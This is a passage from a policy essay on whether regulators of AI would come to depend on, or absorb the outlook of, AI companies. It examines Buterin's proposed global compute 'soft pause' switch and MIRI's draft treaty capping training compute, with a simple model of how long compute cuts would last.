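Each account predicts something different about officials or the rules they write.

| If policy mainly reflects | One should find |
|---|---|
| Belief absorbed through dependence on companies | Officials who rely most on companies move towards their view over time, and defend it in private |
| Lobbying and political pressure | Officials write rules that they privately consider too weak |
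| The outlook of safety researchers | Rules keep measures that these researchers want and companies oppose |
| Incumbents' wish to burden rivals | Large developers support costly duties that also apply to small ones |
| Officials' existing ideology | Their views hardly change after they begin working with companies |

The public record suggests that lobbying and political pressure explain California's retreat from compulsory outside audits better than the safety researchers' outlook does. Many of these researchers wanted such audits, and the companies' opposition helped to defeat the bill that contained them. But this is only one case, and a governor's fear of driving away business would have had the same effect.

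Researchers could run a larger test using the successive drafts of the European code. They could list every substantive change, check who had asked for it and ask the drafters why they made it. Notes from the time would be more reliable than interviews years later, when people know how the rules turned out. The most useful changes to study would be those on which companies and safety researchers disagreed, because if both wanted a change, its adoption wouldn't show which of them prevailed.

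A change in a company's own framework would test more directly whether officials share its view. If a developer dropped a safeguard that officials had described as necessary, those who had adopted the company's view would probably find its reasons convincing. Those who had used the framework only as a convenient starting point would be more likely to object and ask for the safeguard back.

Governments could also run an experiment in which they give officials the same report on a model's dangers, tell some that the developer wrote it and others that a university did, and ask each official how risky the model is. Officials who have worked closely with AI companies might give more weight to the developer's name than their colleagues do. Varying the quality of the report as well could show whether those officials had learned to recognise good evidence or merely whom to trust.

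## Would an authority over AI computing power be especially exposed?

An international authority that could restrict the computing power, or "compute", used for advanced AI would probably depend on AI companies even more than bank supervisors depend on banks, at least for its hardest decisions. No such authority exists, but two proposals are detailed enough to show what it would have to decide. One is for a switch that could turn off most industrial AI chips for a year or two, and the other is for a treaty limiting how much compute anyone may use to train a new model. The authority could count chips without much help from the companies that build models, but it would need a lot of their help to judge when AI had become dangerous or when it was safe to continue.

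### A switch and a treaty

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed the switch in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He wanted the world to be able to cut its available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment. The purpose of this "soft pause" is "to buy more time for humanity to prepare" (quoted in Windows Central's *Vitalik Buterin proposes a "global soft pause button"*).

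In the most advanced version, every industrial AI chip would contain a secure component that stops it from running unless three major international bodies all sign a permission each week. At least one of the three would have no military ties. A single permission would cover all of these chips worldwide, so nobody could switch off a rival's chips and keep their own running. Consumer hardware would be exempt, which is one reason the cut would be less than 100 per cent.

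Buterin would rather make people legally liable for the harm their AI does than ask for a pause straight away. He would turn to the switch only if he became convinced that liability was too weak. He regards both liability and the switch as stopgaps, because a task that needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop five years later.

The treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, could wipe out humanity. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote a full draft with commentary. The United States and China would lead a coalition and would initially be the only members of its Executive Council. A technical body under a director-general would do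 the daily work. The main rules are these:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, who can see the code and data.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility.
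- Nobody may do research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the rules harder to verify.

People could keep using existing models. If a country broke the rules, the coalition could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, use military force. Scher and colleagues accept that governments don't currently have the political will for this, and they describe many of their numbers as guesses.

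Buterin's authority would let AI development continue until an emergency, whereas MIRI's would restrict it from the start, potentially for decades.

### Who would know what?

Both designs leave someone to decide when to act, how deep to cut, which uses to exempt and when to stop.

| Decision | What the authority needs to know | Who knows it best |
|---|---|---|
| When to act | Whether AI systems are close to causing a catastrophe | The companies developing them, and a few outside evaluators |
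| How deep to cut | How many chips exist, and how quickly developers learn to do more with less | Chip makers and intelligence agencies for the chips; AI companies for efficiency |
| Which uses to exempt | Whether a system built for one purpose could do something dangerous | Whoever is building the system |
| When to lift the restrictions | Whether safety methods work on systems more capable than any yet built | Nobody for certain; many of the best-informed researchers work at AI companies |

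An authority that waits for warning signs has to see them in time. Testing only released models would not have warned it of the Hugging Face break-in. MIRI's draft avoids much of this problem by having the authority act before warning signs appear, on the grounds that nobody can reliably predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do. But the technical body would still have to decide whether a model's behaviour during an approved training run was worrying enough to stop the run.

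The size of Buterin's proposed cut in computing power would depend on how much of the world's supply came from chips with the secure component. Someone would have to decide, years before an emergency, which chips needed that component. In the emergency, the three bodies could only leave those chips on or turn them all off.

Buterin's design also allows no exemptions. He thinks military forces are the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe, and he expects governments to exempt their own forces whenever a rule allows it. MIRI's draft allows exemptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology, safety tests and anything else the director-general considers safe, unless a member of the Executive Council vetoes them. Suppose a drug company wants to train a protein model using five times the permitted compute. The technical body could ask for the code and data, but it would need its own specialists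 to judge whether the model might also help someone design a toxin.

MIRI's draft is vaguest about the conditions for lifting its restrictions. These may include years of success in alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and an established consensus that the field's methods would work on superintelligence. The authority would have to decide whose agreement counted towards that consensus.

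### How long would a 90 per cent cut last?

The choice of how deep to cut shows how much can depend on a number that companies know better than anyone else. Suppose that the most capable model a developer can train depends on its compute multiplied by its algorithmic efficiency, or how much it gets out of each operation. After a 90 per cent cut, the developer has a tenth of its compute and must become ten times as efficient to make up the loss. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, this takes t years, where gᵗ = 10. Therefore:

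t = ln(10) / ln(g)

For a 99 per cent cut, the 10 becomes 100, which doubles the time. The formula also gives the cut an authority would need for the effect to last two years.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to undo a 90% cut | Time to undo a 99% cut | Cut needed for two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 89% |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 97% |
| 16 times | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 99.6% |

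If efficiency triples each year, a 90 per cent cut in computing power is enough for Buterin's longest pause. If efficiency grows sixteenfold each year, developers would make up for that cut in ten months, and even for a 99 per cent cut in less than two years.

Scher and colleagues use the figure of three, from a 2024 study of past progress. Published estimates span roughly the range in the table, partly because they measure different things. A researcher might measure how much less compute a new model needs to predict text as well as an old one, or to match the old one's score on practical tests. Scores on practical tests also reflect improvements in training data and in the fine-tuning after the main training. Companies have the best data for all these measures because they know what their unpublished methods can do and how much compute each experiment used.

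A bank that wants to hold less capital will report a lower probability of default, so its supervisor knows which way to correct the figures. An AI company's incentives are less predictable. If the company expects a cut and wants it to be small, it should claim that efficiency is growing slowly, so that a small cut would stay effective. If it hopes to prevent the cut altogether, it might claim that efficiency is growing so fast that any cut would be useless. An official can't correct for the bias unless she knows which outcome the company wants.

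The formula rests on several simplifying assumptions, and the answer can change a lot if they are wrong:

- **Companies divide their compute as before.** Suppose a company had used 20 per cent of its compute to train its largest model and the rest to serve customers and run experiments. After a 90 per cent cut, it could put everything it had left into training, so its training compute would only halve. With efficiency tripling each year, it would catch up in under eight months instead of 2.1 years.
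- **Efficiency keeps growing at the same rate.** Researchers need chips to test new ideas, so a cut might slow them down and last longer than the table suggests. But progress can also come in jumps. According to the study that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Another discovery of that size would undo most of a 90 per cent cut, and ordinary progress at three times a year would undo the rest in under four months.
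- **Nobody adds chips.** Hidden chips, new factories or faster designs would all shorten the pause.
- **Capability comes only from training.** Caputo points out that companies have also improved their systems by letting them spend more compute on reasoning about each answer, which a measure of training efficiency misses.

A cut in computing power would also leave companies with the models they had already trained. It could limit how many copies run at once, but if one of those models was dangerous, making the next one harder to train would not remove the danger.

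### Banks, phones and compute

No authority over AI computing power exists, so the case that one would be especially exposed to cognitive capture rests on analogy. The table compares such an authority with the two fields that offer the most evidence.

| | Bank supervision | Telecom standards | Compute authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | Dozens of large banks with their own risk models | Hundreds at 3GPP, though nine submitted 60% of the papers | A handful of frontier AI developers and a few chip makers |
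| Independent experts | Academics and central banks' own economists | Academics, where specifications are public; rivals also check one another | Few with experience of building frontier models |
| Feedback from past failures | Loan defaults every year and trading losses every day, but severe crises are rare | Faulty connections show up quickly, but security flaws can stay hidden for decades | Smaller incidents, but no catastrophe from which to learn |
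| Secrecy | Supervisors see confidential data that the public can't | Mostly open, with exceptions such as the TETRA ciphers | Trade secrets and national security |
| Time to decide | Basel II took about six years | Months or years | Perhaps days or weeks in an emergency |

The shortage of independent experts is probably the most serious difference. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that the people critical to frontier development number in the hundreds. In 2025 David Luan, who ran a research lab at Amazon, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to build a frontier model. Scher and colleagues use these figures to show that governments could keep track of the people who matter. With so few of them, an authority would probably also struggle to recruit anyone with that experience who had not worked for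 one of the companies.

Weak feedback is almost as serious a problem. Defaults eventually exposed the German banks' optimistic models, but an authority that decided against a pause might be badly wrong for years before anything happened. If it ordered a pause and no catastrophe followed, it could not easily tell whether the pause had prevented one or had been unnecessary. Mistaken beliefs could therefore last a long time, whether they came from companies or from their critics.

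Short deadlines make it harder for an official to collect her own evidence. Under MIRI's draft, the director-general can change the limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. With a month to justify a stricter limit, she may have to use whatever measurements the companies already have. Secrecy also makes her decision harder for outsiders to check. The draft lets inspectors examine a company's code and data but, understandably, forbids them to take any of it away.

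The analogy with bank supervision is weaker on personal ties. Bank examiners and bankers expect to deal with each other for years, while a compute authority would exist partly to stop companies from doing what they most want to do. Its officials might see the companies as opponents and so be less likely to adopt their outlook out of friendship or admiration. The comparison is therefore better evidence that the authority would depend on the companies than that its officials would come to share their views.

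### Chips can be counted

Much of the authority's work would involve physical objects, which officials can count without relying on a company's theory of risk. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that frontier AI needs many specialised chips, whose supply chain is highly concentrated. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced processors in them, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print those processors.

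Large data centres are also hard to hide. One H100 uses 700 watts, so 100,000 draw 70 megawatts before cooling, and satellite images can show the power lines. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000 and think finding fewer than 100 might be quite difficult. They also estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so even a careful count could miss enough chips to matter.

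Counting chips would also make the authority depend partly on different companies. Sales records come from Nvidia and other firms that profit from selling more chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that cloud providers could verify how customers use chips under domestic rules, but some of the largest providers, such as Google, also develop frontier models. The authority could check what these firms told it against satellite images and electricity records.

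A count can show whether a country has carried out a 90 per cent cut, but not how long the cut will delay AI progress, and it is only a little help in judging exemptions. With 2025 methods, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so inspectors could prevent large-scale training by allowing only slow cables. Finding out what a running model is doing is harder. Scher (2025) acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that it is difficult to tell benign AI from dangerous AI when checking whether countries are complying.

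### A fixed cap needs little judgement

An official can enforce a cap of 10²⁴ operations without deciding whether a particular model is dangerous. In this respect the cap resembles the leverage ratio, which ignores a bank's own view of its risks. The cap is also fairly easy to check. Sixteen H100s working at a realistic pace would take about a week to reach 10²² operations, the level at which the draft requires approval, but two years to reach the cap.

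But the cap gets weaker as efficiency improves. If efficiency triples each year, in three years a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would be about as capable as one trained with 2.7 × 10²⁵ today, which is well above the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵. The authority would have to keep lowering the cap, and would need an estimate of efficiency to do so.

Scher and colleagues want to restrict research that makes training more efficient, so that the cap on compute lasts longer. Officials would then have to judge research as well as compute, deciding which projects bring superintelligence closer and keeping a list of approved training methods. Suppose a hospital's researchers find a way to train a model that reads X-rays with less compute. An official would have to decide whether the same method could help someone train a general-purpose model, and the people best able to advise her would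 be those who have built such models.

A rule based on one measure can also miss the models it is meant to cover. Buterin criticises SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, for relying on training costs. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the Chinese company DeepSeek soon produced an advanced model for only $6 million, according to Buterin.

A fixed cap applies from the start, so the authority doesn't have to decide when to act. The cap also sets the depth of the initial cut. The authority still has to decide who gets exemptions, unless the rules allow none, and when to lift the restrictions, unless the rules set an end date.

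### Rivals may expose one another

A company that loses business in a pause has good reason to report a competitor that cheats. It could also have the expertise to challenge the competitor's efficiency claims, as engineers at 3GPP challenge one another's proposals. Governments have an even stronger motive. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would each run their own verification, and the technical body would have to give both of them everything it learned.

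The draft also requires inspectors from both countries to approve each large training run, rather than taking turns as American bank examiners did. It protects informants and offers them asylum, which would help if employees knew something that rivals couldn't see from outside.

A surprise inspection requires the consent of the whole Executive Council. If the United States suspected a secret project in China, China could refuse. American intelligence agencies could still watch the site from outside, but the technical body might never get in.

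Governments may also defend their own companies, as bank regulators did in the Basel talks. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement they propose would give up America's lead in AI, so an American official would have a reason to accept evidence from American companies that the limits were too strict.

Rivalry best protects a regulator against claims that one side wants to disprove, such as claims about how many chips a country has or whether a company deserves an exemption that its competitors lack. It protects much less when every company wants the same thing. After a year without new models, all of them might say their safety methods had improved enough to resume, and none would gain from disagreeing.

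### The authority might absorb an alarmist outlook

Many of the experts most willing to work for a compute authority would probably already fear a catastrophe. MIRI's draft begins by declaring its parties "alarmed" at the prospect that superintelligence would lead to everyone's death. An official who joined a body founded on that fear might find it hard to say that a danger had passed, especially if her job would end with the restrictions.

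Officials could acquire the belief as captured regulators do, by learning the subject from people who share one view of it. This would not be regulatory capture as usually defined, because the regulated firms would not benefit, but the public could lose useful medicines or services. Buterin worries about centralised expertise more generally. He blames it for the World Health Organization's years-long failure to accept that Covid spread through the air, a mistake that didn't require industry pressure.

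An alarmist outlook could affect all four decisions. The authority might act too early, restrict too much, refuse harmless exemptions and keep the restrictions after the danger had passed. It could make these mistakes while still depending on companies for its facts. An official might worry too much about superintelligence and still believe a company that told her its medical model was safe.

Some companies might even encourage the alarm. MIRI's draft lets developers keep running models they trained before the agreement, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 that were trained with more compute than the cap allows. A newcomer could not legally train a model on the same scale. The company with the best model when the agreement began might therefore welcome a long pause, because nobody could overtake it. It would gain much less from Buterin's switch, which would stop its own industrial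 chips too.

| Objection | When to act | How deep to cut | Which uses to exempt | When to lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips can be counted | Little help | Shows the physical cut, not how long it will last | Helps tell training from running a model | Little help |
| A fixed cap needs little judgement | Settles it | Settles it at first | Only if there are no exemptions | Only with a fixed end date |
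| Rivals expose one another | Helps if they know of each other's incidents | Helps test claims about efficiency | Helps if an exemption hurts a competitor | Little help if all want to resume |
| The outlook may be alarmist | Might act too early | Might cut too deep | Might refuse too many | Might wait too long |

### Relying less on the companies' judgement

The authority could choose a cut deep enough to work even if efficiency grew at the highest credible rate. For a one-year pause with a sixteenfold efficiency gain, the formula gives a cut of about 94 per cent. The authority would then have less need to know which estimate was right, and companies would gain less by disputing it. But if efficiency only tripled each year, a 67 per cent cut would have been enough, and everyone would have lost far more computing power than necessary.

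The authority could also make its own measurements of efficiency. MIRI's draft lets the technical body test new models trained below the cap, to learn what a given amount of compute can achieve. An authority with its own chips could also train a model of the same size every year, using the best methods it knew. Like the Federal Reserve's stress-test models, this would give officials a figure that didn't come from the firms. They would still miss any method that a company had kept secret, so their estimate would probably be too low.

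Requiring companies to prove their case would make it harder for them to benefit from withholding information. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body can refuse a training run if it doesn't get enough access to the data, so a company that wants permission has a reason to disclose. Officials would still need enough expertise to notice if the company had chosen an easy test, and to assess exemptions. Agreeing on a short list of exempt uses before any pause began would at least let them examine each one without a deadline.

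Voting rules affect which mistakes the authority is likely to make. Under Buterin's scheme, all three bodies must sign for the chips to run, so a company that wanted to prevent a pause would have to win over all three. A single alarmist body could stop the world's industrial AI chips by refusing to sign. Under MIRI's draft, a permanent change to the limits needs the agreement of both the United States and China. If efficiency improved and the cap needed to fall, a company could block the change by persuading just one of the two governments.

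The switch also depends on chips that nobody yet makes in quantity. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop on-chip controls that could resist a capable government, and manufacturers would then have to build them into new chips or add them to old ones. That delay would give an authority time to recruit and train its own staff and to study AI systems before it had to make an urgent decision about them.

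None of these choices does much to reduce the companies' influence over the decision to lift the restrictions. A fixed end date would remove that influence, but the pause would then end whether or not AI had become safer. Letting the authority extend the pause would solve that problem, but the authority would again need someone to tell it whether the safety methods worked. It could rely less on the companies by agreeing on the necessary tests before the pause began and paying outside researchers to run them. However, those researchers would need access to the most capable models, which the companies own.
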